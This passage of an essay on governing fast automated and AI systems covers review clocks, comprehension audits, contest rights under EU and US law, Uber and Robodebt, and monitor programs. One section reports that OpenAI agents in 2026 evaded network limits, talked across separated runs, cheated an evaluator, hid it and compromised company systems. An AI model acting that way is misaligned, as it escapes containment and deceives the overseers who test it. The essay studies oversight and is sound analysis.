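- *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that somebody defined before it began. The review covers what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

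They avoid the phrase "time to understand" because understanding may never be complete, whereas a review ends once it has covered a scope fixed in advance. They acknowledge that, as a result, a team can finish on time and still be wrong.

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat checking that takes longer than building as a warning sign, but they deny that control is necessarily lost at that point, since nothing requires a proper review to take less time than training. One laboratory might build a system in six months and need nine to review it, but wait for the review before starting anything new. Another might build in six months, finish its review in one, and go ahead even though the review found a serious problem. The second laboratory's practice is worse, even though its review takes less time relative to building.

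The second laboratory has built up *review debt*, which arises when a developer trains or releases a new generation before anyone has adequately assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and changes in capability found in the previous one. To limit it, the laboratory publishes a rule in advance listing what it must finish before the next consequential step. The rule might require it to complete certain evaluations, review serious incidents, and either resolve each listed uncertainty or explicitly accept it. The rule has been compared to quarantine, when ships waited outside the harbour because checking them was slower than sailing.

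The option to accept an uncertainty is a weak point, because a laboratory in a hurry could clear its debt by signing off on every one. The proposal wouldn't prevent this, but it would make it embarrassing. A named person has to take responsibility for each consequential decision, and an independent supervisor would check whether the laboratory had met its conditions and publish any override.

The supervisor would also keep both clocks, because the laboratory could otherwise start the building clock late and stop it early. The supervisor would record the building time in stages, keep the raw logs and publish any change in the counting rules. Until such a supervisor exists, the laboratory would keep the clocks itself and say so. The authors expect people to game the numbers as soon as the numbers matter. They also concede that rules don't eliminate discretion but move it to the people who define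 the conditions and judge whether the laboratory has met them.

The paper is about who controls the speed, and it states that "[n]othing in this paper asks anyone to slow down." A laboratory could publish its two clocks and its rule next week and keep to its existing schedule. But the rule is meant to determine when a pause is needed, so a laboratory that obeyed its own rule would have a pace limit, set by unfinished work rather than the calendar. The paper leaves binding consequences to a later contract among several laboratories, because one that stopped alone would fall behind.

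### From May to July at OpenAI

Their main example comes from OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Partway through, the company erased a message board that the agents had set up and rebuilt the service behind it. Once the evaluations resumed, the agents needed only days to make another.

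People with full access to the systems therefore took about two months to get from the first visible signs to an adequate understanding. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat this as evidence that laboratories should record the time between a warning sign and a proper assessment, not as a general ratio. By contrast, Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered, reproduced or verified that year's escapes from test environments, including OpenAI's.

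The example supports the case for slower *release* less well than it first appears, because these agents were running in internal training and tests, and a delay in public release would not have affected them. A rule would have had to cover the next training run or evaluation, and the phrase "next consequential step" is broad enough to do so. It is also unclear that the engineers were short of time. An audit in May might have found what the July audit found, in which case the company needed to check sooner and could have kept its pace. A mandatory stop until someone had explained the traffic would have forced that earlier audit, which seems to be the best argument for a rule written in advance.

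### Examining the people who did the work

The team that reviews a finished system depends on its developers to explain how they made it, but increasingly the developers may not know. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues found signs that human reviewers in open-source AI projects are paying less attention to each line. They argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They propose a *comprehension audit*, an independent oral test of whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. Failing the test would trigger a halt.

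The audit applies to a *contribution*, a unit of research or engineering that a person or team is accountable for. It could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the laboratory trains its models. A contribution can be any size. It may include the work of hundreds of AI agents running at once, and whoever directed them and accepted the results is accountable for all of it.

Auditors would need expert technical knowledge of the field and would work inside the laboratory for months. They would monitor its projects and examine those that are important, new or show signs that nobody read the work carefully. They would pick others at random, so that they can follow trends and teams cannot predict who will be next. They would prepare from the code, experimental results and decision records without telling the contributors. If the records show good understanding, or the risk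 is low, the auditors could stop there and file a short report explaining why. However, they must examine the randomly chosen projects in person.

The contributors then get short notice of a meeting of, say, ninety minutes, much like a thesis defence. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and what changed along the way. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors follow up on weak answers, and contributors must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. No one has to know everything, as long as someone in the room can answer questions on each important point.

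The team must thoroughly understand the design, the software and the process it followed, and be quite familiar with its findings and how it analysed them. It doesn't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, beyond what the industry generally knows.

A team can receive one of three grades. It passes if it shows acceptable understanding throughout, even with small gaps. It passes conditionally if it falls short in a less critical area, and it then has a deadline to fix the problem. It fails if it has a single critical gap or a pattern of poor answers about something important. After a failure, the contributors stop developing that work, and the laboratory pauses the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and has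 to withdraw its earlier releases. A team that doesn't hold the meeting in time also faces a halt until it does.

Contributors or their managers can appeal to an audit review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that appealing does not give contributors extra time to study. The halt stays in force during the appeal. Failing is not supposed to harm anyone's pay or career, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

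The audit, like a cap on decisions tied to the capacity to hear appeals, sets no fixed speed. A team can go as fast as it likes as long as it understands its work. Otherwise, it has to slow its agents down, write better documentation or put more people on the project.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small part of what a laboratory produces, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits would reveal a widespread problem. Suppose a quarter of all contributions would fail. One chosen at random then passes with a probability of 0.75, two in a row both pass with a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, and *n* in a row all pass with a probability of 0.75ⁿ. For a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, the chance that everything passes has to fall to 1%:

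0.75ⁿ = 0.01

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(0.75) = ln(0.01). In general:

**n = ln(1 − detection probability) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate)**

Here, n = −4.6052 ÷ −0.2877, or about 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short of 99%, so the laboratory needs 17, which the paper suggests as a modest budget for one quarter of the year. Rarer failures take many more audits to find:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
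|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that auditors choose at random, that failures are independent of one another, and that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If well-spoken teams could persuade auditors to pass half of the failures, a true failure rate of 25% would produce failing grades in only 12.5% of audits, and the laboratory would need 35 audits for the same 99% chance.

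Random audits can miss rare failures. If 5% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would all pass about 42% of the time. A laboratory could therefore report a perfect quarter even though nobody understood one in twenty of its projects. For this reason, the proposal calls for auditors to follow warning signs as well as sample at random when failures are rare.

When an audit finds a failure, it also halts only the work that failed and whatever depends on it, while unaudited projects continue. If audits change the pace of a whole laboratory, it will be mostly because people prepare for an audit they might face, or because one failure leads to closer scrutiny of everyone else. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to prepare, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

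### Objections to the audits

A team that approved an AI's work without reading it could cram for a few days and pass the audit. The short notice is meant to leave too little time for this, and the unscripted follow-up questions are meant to expose rehearsed answers. Auditors can also look for documents showing that the team understood the work when approving it. A team that crams successfully does end up understanding the work, but only after approving it, and it may not study the next project unless an auditor calls.

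Auditors may go easy on a laboratory that pays them or can withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the strongest protection would be mandatory outside audits in which the laboratory does not choose its auditor, with further oversight of the auditors. They admit that current practice is far from this. Few organisations have the expertise, there are few leading laboratories to work for, and those laboratories take part voluntarily, so they consider the auditors' independence doubtful.

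A more basic difficulty is that nobody fully understands modern AI models, so every team might fail an honest examination. The comprehension audit avoids this by exempting the causes of a model's behaviour, but the exemption leaves out much of what worries Horvitz and West. The audit can establish only that people understand how they made a system. A team could explain every line of its training code and still have no idea why the trained model deceives its users. The predefined review behind the second clock goes further, because the reviewers have to list what remains unexplained.

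No laboratory has tried a comprehension audit yet, and its proponents call their grading rules immature. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding a failure if 10% of contributions would fail. Two auditors would work on it full-time for about three months, spending roughly 1,000 hours between them, and the laboratory's staff would spend about 150. The auditors would also have to agree on at least 90% of their ratings. Because the pilot would not halt anything, it could not show how a laboratory behaves when a failed audit threatens a launch. If the grades were good, it also could not show whether the staff understand their work or the test is too easy. The proponents concede this second point, but say the pilot could still establish whether the method is reliable and how much work it takes.

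1,150 hours is very little compared with what the leading laboratories spend. The main burden of the scheme would come from the halts, and nobody can estimate its size until a laboratory has tried the scheme.

### Experts and everyone else

Both schemes test what experts understand. The second clock measures how long a specialist team needs, and the audit examines a laboratory's own staff, so neither would have helped Lucy M., the Texan courier, very much.

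Publishing the results would be of some use to the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the two durations published with the reviewers' open questions and disagreements, and Bodkin and colleagues favour public reports with confidential details removed. A list of what nobody can yet explain about a new model would give journalists and legislators more to ask about than a passing grade would. It still would not meet Leo XIV's demand that communities be able to take part while the decision is open.

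A supervisor could partly achieve this by adding affected people to the review. Before a delivery company switched to a new model, for example, reviewers could show fifty couriers the notices it produces, some with planted errors, and count how many couriers spotted the errors and knew how to challenge them. This would add a few weeks to the checking time, and it would measure whether couriers could contest a decision, which neither the clock nor the audit does now.

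## The case that explanation and appeal are enough

If a courier needs a way to contest a decision, the law can require one directly without limiting the software's speed. On this view, a platform may close her account in a millisecond, as long as it tells her, gives its reasons and reopens the account if she turns out to be right. People then review the decisions that somebody disputes, and everyone else gets a quick answer.

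Appeals are attractive because the person affected often has information the software lacks, for instance a photograph showing that she did leave the parcel on the doorstep. A reviewer checking a random sample of files would rarely find that out. The organisation still needs enough staff to hear the challenges, as the benefits agency assumed when it capped notices. Most of the disagreement is about timing, because an appeal may succeed only after the damage is done.

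### What a right to contest could look like

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, two American law professors, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They model it on due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before government takes away someone's liberty or property. American proposals at the time, such as audits before release, mostly concerned whole systems. Kaminski and Urban want the right in addition to such rules, so they do not claim that appeals alone are enough.

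They show that a "right to contest" can mean very different things. A law can set out a precise procedure or only a loose standard, and it can stop at procedure or also say what entitles a person to win. Two of their American examples, copyright notices and credit card disputes, both have precise procedures and both cope with enormous volume. They treat the waiting period in opposite ways:

- Under copyright law, a platform that wants to keep its legal protection takes a video down soon after receiving a complaint. If the uploader objects, the video normally goes back up 10 to 14 working days later, unless the complainant sues.
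- Under credit card law, a customer who disputes a charge within 60 days of the bill does not have to pay it while the card company investigates, which may take up to 90 days.

Both the uploader and the cardholder can contest what a fast system did, but only the uploader bears the loss while the dispute is pending.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention,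 express a view and contest the decision.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 banned such decisions or merely allowed people to object to them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, holding that the article prohibits them in principle, whether or not anyone invokes it.

A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the judgment after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that only lenders made decisions. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself the decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA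 would have owed OQ no explanation, and the lender generally would not have had one to give.

The ruling makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by adding a final human reviewer who nearly always follows the software. But the article does not address speed. If one of the exceptions applies, software can decide at once and a human can review the decision later. The GDPR gives an organisation a month to respond to a request under Article 22, and two more months if the request is complex. Keegan Lee's appeal against DoorDash took three months, and a European platform could take as long over a complex case without missing the deadline.

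### What an explanation must contain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Her score was in fact good, according to Recent ECL's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. The court enforcing that ruling then asked the EU's Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

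The Court's answer, summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), was that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access and protecting trade* notes that sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the result the agency reported to CK differed from the one it had actually calculated, it also had to explain the discrepancy.

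A company that considers some of this a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

This is a demanding standard, and it ties explanation to the ability to challenge. The part about changing the data is the weakest because, as Huang and Grote argued, a counterfactual is a poor way to find errors. It would help CK more to know which data the agency used, because she could check whether they were hers and correct. The remedy was slow, though. The Austrian court sent its questions in 2022 and got its answer in February 2025, in a case over a contract worth €120 a year. Later customers benefit from the ruling without repeating the case, but few people would have persisted as CK did.

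### Newer laws

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that sort job applicants, manage workers, assess creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The article requires a person to check each decision only in some uses of biometric identification. Under Article 86, a person significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

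Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. *Right to explanation*, a legal blog post, considers what Article 86 adds now that the Court has found such a right in the GDPR. It mainly adds coverage of decisions in which a person took a real part, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. An applicant may find these decisions just as hard to understand as fully automated ones.

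Both articles had a start date of 2 August 2026. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in March that the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament had each adopted a position on extending the Act's August deadlines. Both favoured 2 December 2027 for the systems described above. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On that timetable, Article 14 will not bind these systems until December 2027. It is less clear whether Article 86 is delayed too, because the Commission's proposal postponed the chapter containing Article 14 and the test for what counts as high-risk, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before the end of 2027 will probably face an argument about whether it has taken effect.

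The Platform Work Directive sets much stricter rules for decisions about people like Lucy M. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks, and if the decision infringed her rights, it must correct the decision or compensate her. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) described that work as still under way in August. Seattle's ordinance gives workers 14 days' notice, but the directive doesn't guarantee any, so a European courier can still have her account closed without warning and receive the reasons only that day.

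Britain, by contrast, replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as it informs people, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Of these laws, the British one comes closest to the view that explanation and appeal are enough.

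In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar change, rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. An organisation could then decide by software alone even if a human could have taken the same decision, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that seems to have dropped the change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). In August, PPC Land still described the text as in flux.

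Replacing a ban with a right to object puts the burden on the people affected, and many don't know their rights. PPC Land reports that research by the Dutch regulator found nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

Uber received by far the largest fine yet for breaking Article 22, over software that suspended or closed drivers' accounts in Europe between 2018 and 2022. The software tracked people's driving and customer ratings. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that it suspended drivers when the data suggested, for example, that they had taken detours to inflate a fare or accepted trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers with low ratings and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. "There was no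 human assessment here," the Dutch data protection authority wrote in a statement quoted in Paganini's *When the Algorithm Fires You* (2026).

The case began in France, where 171 drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained on their behalf to the French regulator, CNIL. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, gives 2019 in its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026). The file passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

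On 21 August 2026 the authority announced a fine of €824,990,000, the second largest under the GDPR. It found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had also told drivers too little about them. The fine was 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. The law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, which would have been roughly €1.78 billion.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that few drivers were affected, and that it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber says it ended the automated fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations for ratings in 2022.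 Uber says its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions.

The figure of 126 is a poor guide to how many people the software harmed, because it covers a single year and leaves out everyone suspended over suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total. The dispute over permanent deactivations matters more, because a finding that people rather than software made those decisions would remove the worst part of the case. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* appeared in October.

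Whatever the courts decide, the drivers waited about six years between the complaint and the fine, and the fine does not repay lost earnings. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation, according to Sterling.

### Speed, secrecy or the missing human

When she announced the fine, Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next" (quoted in Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*). But suddenness was not one of the violations. The ban on fully automated decisions would still have applied if Uber's software had taken two weeks over each case with nobody looking, but not if a competent person had examined the evidence and suspended the driver within five minutes.

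The main violation was that no human was involved. Secrecy was a separate violation. Even if Uber had told every driver exactly how the software worked, it would still have needed to involve a human or qualify for one of the three exceptions.

Even so, the authority's remedy restricts pace. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," Verdier said. If human review must come first, a platform that complies can suspend drivers only as fast as its staff can review their cases.

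Human review does not guarantee that anyone listens to the driver. In an earlier case over drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, a court found that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Staff in Kraków had made the decisions remotely and given the drivers no chance to be heard, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Australia's workplace tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider because its employees had focused on his rating, which had fallen below 85%, and had not considered his side. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making*. Those employees could have spent another week on the rider's file and still got it wrong, because they never asked him.

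### A hearing before the harm, or after

American courts considered when hearings should take place long before software made the decisions. New York City used to give welfare recipients seven days' notice and a chance to reply in writing before it stopped their payments, with a full hearing afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first. Recipients had to be allowed to speak in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer, and an impartial official had to decide and give reasons.

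The Court's main reason was that someone wrongly cut off from welfare loses "the very means by which to live" while waiting. It added that a person who has to spend the day finding food and rent cannot effectively challenge a welfare office. This is a serious problem for the view that an appeal can always come later, because the harm can make people less able to appeal.

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, predicted that if officials could not easily stop payments, they would investigate applicants for longer before starting payments, and some needy people would never receive any. A platform that had to keep drivers on during an appeal might likewise become slower to accept new ones.

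Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is due:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk of a wrongful decision under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

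George Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits did not depend on being poor, so the Court assumed that recipients were less likely to be destitute without them. Decisions about disability rested largely on doctors' written reports, which the Court thought more reliable than the disputed facts of a welfare case. Hearings for everyone would also have been expensive, since benefits would continue while recipients waited.

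The first of these assumptions was not true of Eldridge. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. The Court also knew that a full appeal took more than a year.

The risk of error was hard to measure even then. The parties put the reversal rate anywhere from 3.3% of all terminations to 58.6% of those that went to a hearing, depending on how they counted. If both figures describe the same terminations, only about one in 18 reached a hearing (3.3 ÷ 58.6). The low figure is evidence of an accurate system only if the other 17 were correct, and nobody had checked them.

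Due process binds governments, not companies such as Uber, but the three factors are a sensible way to assess decisions by either. Deactivating a driver over low ratings resembles *Goldberg*, because the driver's income is at stake and ratings depend on disputed encounters with strangers. A one-day hold on suspicion of fraud is closer to *Mathews*, if it really lasts one day. The third factor needs care when software makes the decisions, because an agency that sends ten times as many notices can argue that hearings would cost ten times as much. A court that accepted this argument without scrutiny would reward the agency for sending more notices.

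### What late correction cost in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when correction comes years after the harm. The government took the annual income in benefit recipients' tax records, spread it evenly over the year, compared it with the earnings they had reported, and demanded repayment of the difference.

A woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then spent the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record would show A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits. Before Robodebt, officials treated such mismatches as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, she would have had to find old payslips to disprove the debt, or accept the average.

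People did have rights of appeal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit cases, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of the ruling. The scheme ran for another 32 months, until November 2019, and stopped shortly before the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. Amato had found out about the debt only when the government took her tax refund.

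By then the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In a settlement the Federal Court approved in 2021, it agreed to refund the money, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Including legal costs, the government has agreed to pay about 78 cents on top of each dollar it refunds.

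Money could not repair all of the harm. The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had questioned the legality of income averaging in 2014, before the scheme began.

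Someone who favours explanation and appeal can fairly object that Robodebt didn't properly offer either. The letters did not explain the averaging, and recipients had to disprove their debts. A slower Robodebt would also have used the same false arithmetic, though on fewer people. By common estimates, the government went from about 20,000 investigations a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

But better letters would not have fixed the failure that followed Carney's ruling. A recipient appealed, an independent person understood the error, and the recipient won, yet the system kept making the same error against everyone else. Individual appeals protect the public only if someone has to stop the use of a method once an appeal shows it is wrong. When a tribunal rejects a method, a law could suspend every decision that relies on it until a higher court rules. This would be a circuit breaker triggered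 by a legal finding, and it could have halted the scheme in 2017.

### When an appeal suspends the decision

The obvious way to protect people in urgent need during an appeal is to put the decision on hold. *Goldberg* requires this for welfare, and American law does the same for disputed credit card charges. Congress also softened the result of *Mathews*. Since 1983, people whose disability benefits are ended because the agency finds that their health has improved have been able to keep the payments until a hearing if they ask promptly, though they may have to repay the money if they lose.

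An appeal that suspends a decision is a limit on pace, because it delays the decision's effect for as long as the review lasts. The organisation must either wait before acting on the software's conclusion or act at once and undo the action as soon as an appeal arrives. Anyone who thinks appeals must suspend serious decisions has therefore accepted a limit on pace, though a narrower one than a waiting period for everybody, since it delays only the decisions that somebody challenges.

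Whether it is worth suspending a decision depends on how often appeals succeed. Let *s* be the share that succeed, *h* the harm that a wrongly treated person suffers for each week the decision stands, and *g* the harm from each week that a correct decision is on hold. If reviewers get the appeals right, suspension does less harm when:

**s × h > (1 − s) × g**

Platforms reverse 30% of the content moderation decisions that European users appeal. At that rate, suspending a decision during its appeal is better if a week of wrongful loss is more than 2.3 times as bad as a week's delay to a correct decision (0.7 ÷ 0.3). If 10% of all decisions were wrong, holding back every decision would be better only if wrongful loss were more than nine times as bad as delay (0.9 ÷ 0.1). The threshold is lower for appealed decisions because people with good grounds are more likely to complain.

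The length of the appeal cancels out of the formula, but it strongly affects incentives. If a decision stands during the appeal, a slow review costs the courier money and the platform almost nothing. If the appeal suspends the decision, the platform has to keep working with a courier it wants to remove until the review is finished, which gives it a reason to hire more reviewers.

Suspending decisions during appeals also gives people who know they are in the wrong a reason to appeal. If enough of them did so to halve the success rate to 15%, wrongful loss would have to be 5.7 times as bad. Requiring losers to repay the money, as with disability benefits, discourages hopeless appeals but also deters honest people who can't be sure of winning. And some decisions should take effect at once whatever the success rate, such as suspending a driver whom a passenger has accused of assault. In that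 case *g* is very large, and the driver's best protection is a review within a day or two, with back pay if he is cleared.

None of this helps with decisions that are over before anyone could object. *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a class action document published by the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak), sets out a claim that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software chooses which driver gets a trip. By the time a driver asks why a fare went to someone else, the passenger has usually arrived. One fare is too small to appeal over and there is nothing left to suspend, but thousands of these choices add up to a driver's income. Drivers can contest them only in bulk, by proving how the system treats them over months, as this class action tries to do.

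## The case for governing fast systems without human review of each decision

Nobody could review every fare that Uber's software assigns. But a regulator could decide in advance which facts the software may use, and a second program could check every assignment against that rule. People would then set the rules and leave individual cases to machines. Other supporters of fast systems judge them more by results than by rules. They would use a system that nobody can explain if it makes fewer harmful mistakes than the people it replaces.

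On both views, something else can replace human understanding of each decision. If either view is right, an organisation can keep its speed and still be accountable for what its systems do.

### Rules that software enforces

In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, software engineer Rahul Chandel describes his frustration with human review. His team ran a platform that sent two million confirmations and compliance notices a second across 47 markets, and every new algorithm had to wait weeks for legal and compliance reviews. He proposes writing the rules in machine-readable form. Software would block any algorithm that broke the rules of the country it was meant for, quarantine suspicious payments, log every decision and halt activity that crossed a limit.

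When people write the rules and a program checks each decision against them, the human work grows with the number of rules instead of the number of decisions. A benefits agency might forbid its software to end a disability payment without a medical report from the past year. Anyone can read that rule and argue about it, and a program can check a million termination notices against it almost at once.

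A reader objected in the comments that governing requires the governor to be separate from the governed, and that people dispute law and ethics too much to write them into code. Chandel replied that people would still write the rules, and that he had routine work such as fraud detection in mind, not criminal justice or medical coverage. In a complicated case, the software would stop and call a person. He reports that his systems have been more reliable than manual review, but gives no figures.

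He concedes a lot in his reply. Uber's software was detecting fraud when it suspended drivers, and losing an income is not routine for the driver. The software also has to recognise that a case is complicated before it can call a person, and a missed delivery looks simple until the courier produces a photograph.

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose sorting decisions by risk. AI could handle data entry alone, people would supervise it in content moderation, and people would make the final decisions in robotic surgery. They also want human overrides to take effect, so that a doctor who rejects an AI's diagnosis can replace it. But nobody could approve every move a driverless car makes. For cars, they want society to settle the ethical priorities beforehand, which again amounts to governing by rules.

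### One program checking another

A monitoring program can save a huge amount of human work without slowing anything. Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. A monitor catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct decisions:

- Errors flagged: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- Correct decisions flagged: 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800

People then have to examine 28,800 cases a day. At five minutes each, that takes 400 reviewers, compared with about 13,900 to review everything.

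However, 1,000 wrong decisions a day still get through, because both programs judged them to be fine. If the monitor shared more of the system's blind spots and caught only half of the errors, 5,000 would get through. The monitor would flag only 24,800 cases, so the reviewers would have less to do, and a manager might mistake the shorter queue for an improvement.

The agency can guard against this by having people check a random sample of the decisions the monitor approves. Fourteen reviewers could check about 1,000 a day. They would find about one error a day if the monitor catches 90% of errors, and about five if it catches half. The difference would be clear after a week or two. Sampling takes far fewer reviewers than checking every decision and protects the public in general, but it doesn't help most of the people who received wrong decisions that the monitor approved, so they still need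 a way to appeal.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Software can check some properties of other software with near certainty. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a project with Theorem, described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to take a great deal of expert labor, including 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

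A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical, so nobody has to trust or understand the AI that found it. This is the best example of people safely relying on an opaque system at its own speed, even when no one has understood the proofs.

People still have to understand what the proof establishes. One proof about a library for RISC-V chips shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error, as long as they run a single thread and their input stays below a set size. It doesn't show that the library does anything useful. Likewise, a proof could have confirmed that Australia's Robodebt software divided annual income by 26 correctly, but the debts were unlawful because they relied on that averaging.

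Proofs may be more useful for guaranteeing that a procedure is followed. Nobody can define a fair deactivation mathematically, but engineers can define a rule such as "no account closes until 14 days after the worker receives the reasons". A proof that the surrounding software always obeys that rule would protect couriers even if an opaque model chose which accounts to close, though it would not show that the reasons were true.

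### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge AI by tested results. Doctors often lack the kind of theory that lets engineers explain why a bridge will hold. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium steadies mood.

London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of cancer implied that removing more breast tissue would stop the disease from returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers expected to protect them. They developed cancer and died at higher rates than people who did not take the supplements.

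Doctors' own judgement is also opaque, because the reasons a doctor gives for a diagnosis afterwards may not be what led to it. London concludes that it is a "lethal prejudice" to prefer a simpler model to a more accurate one without evidence of some compensating benefit.

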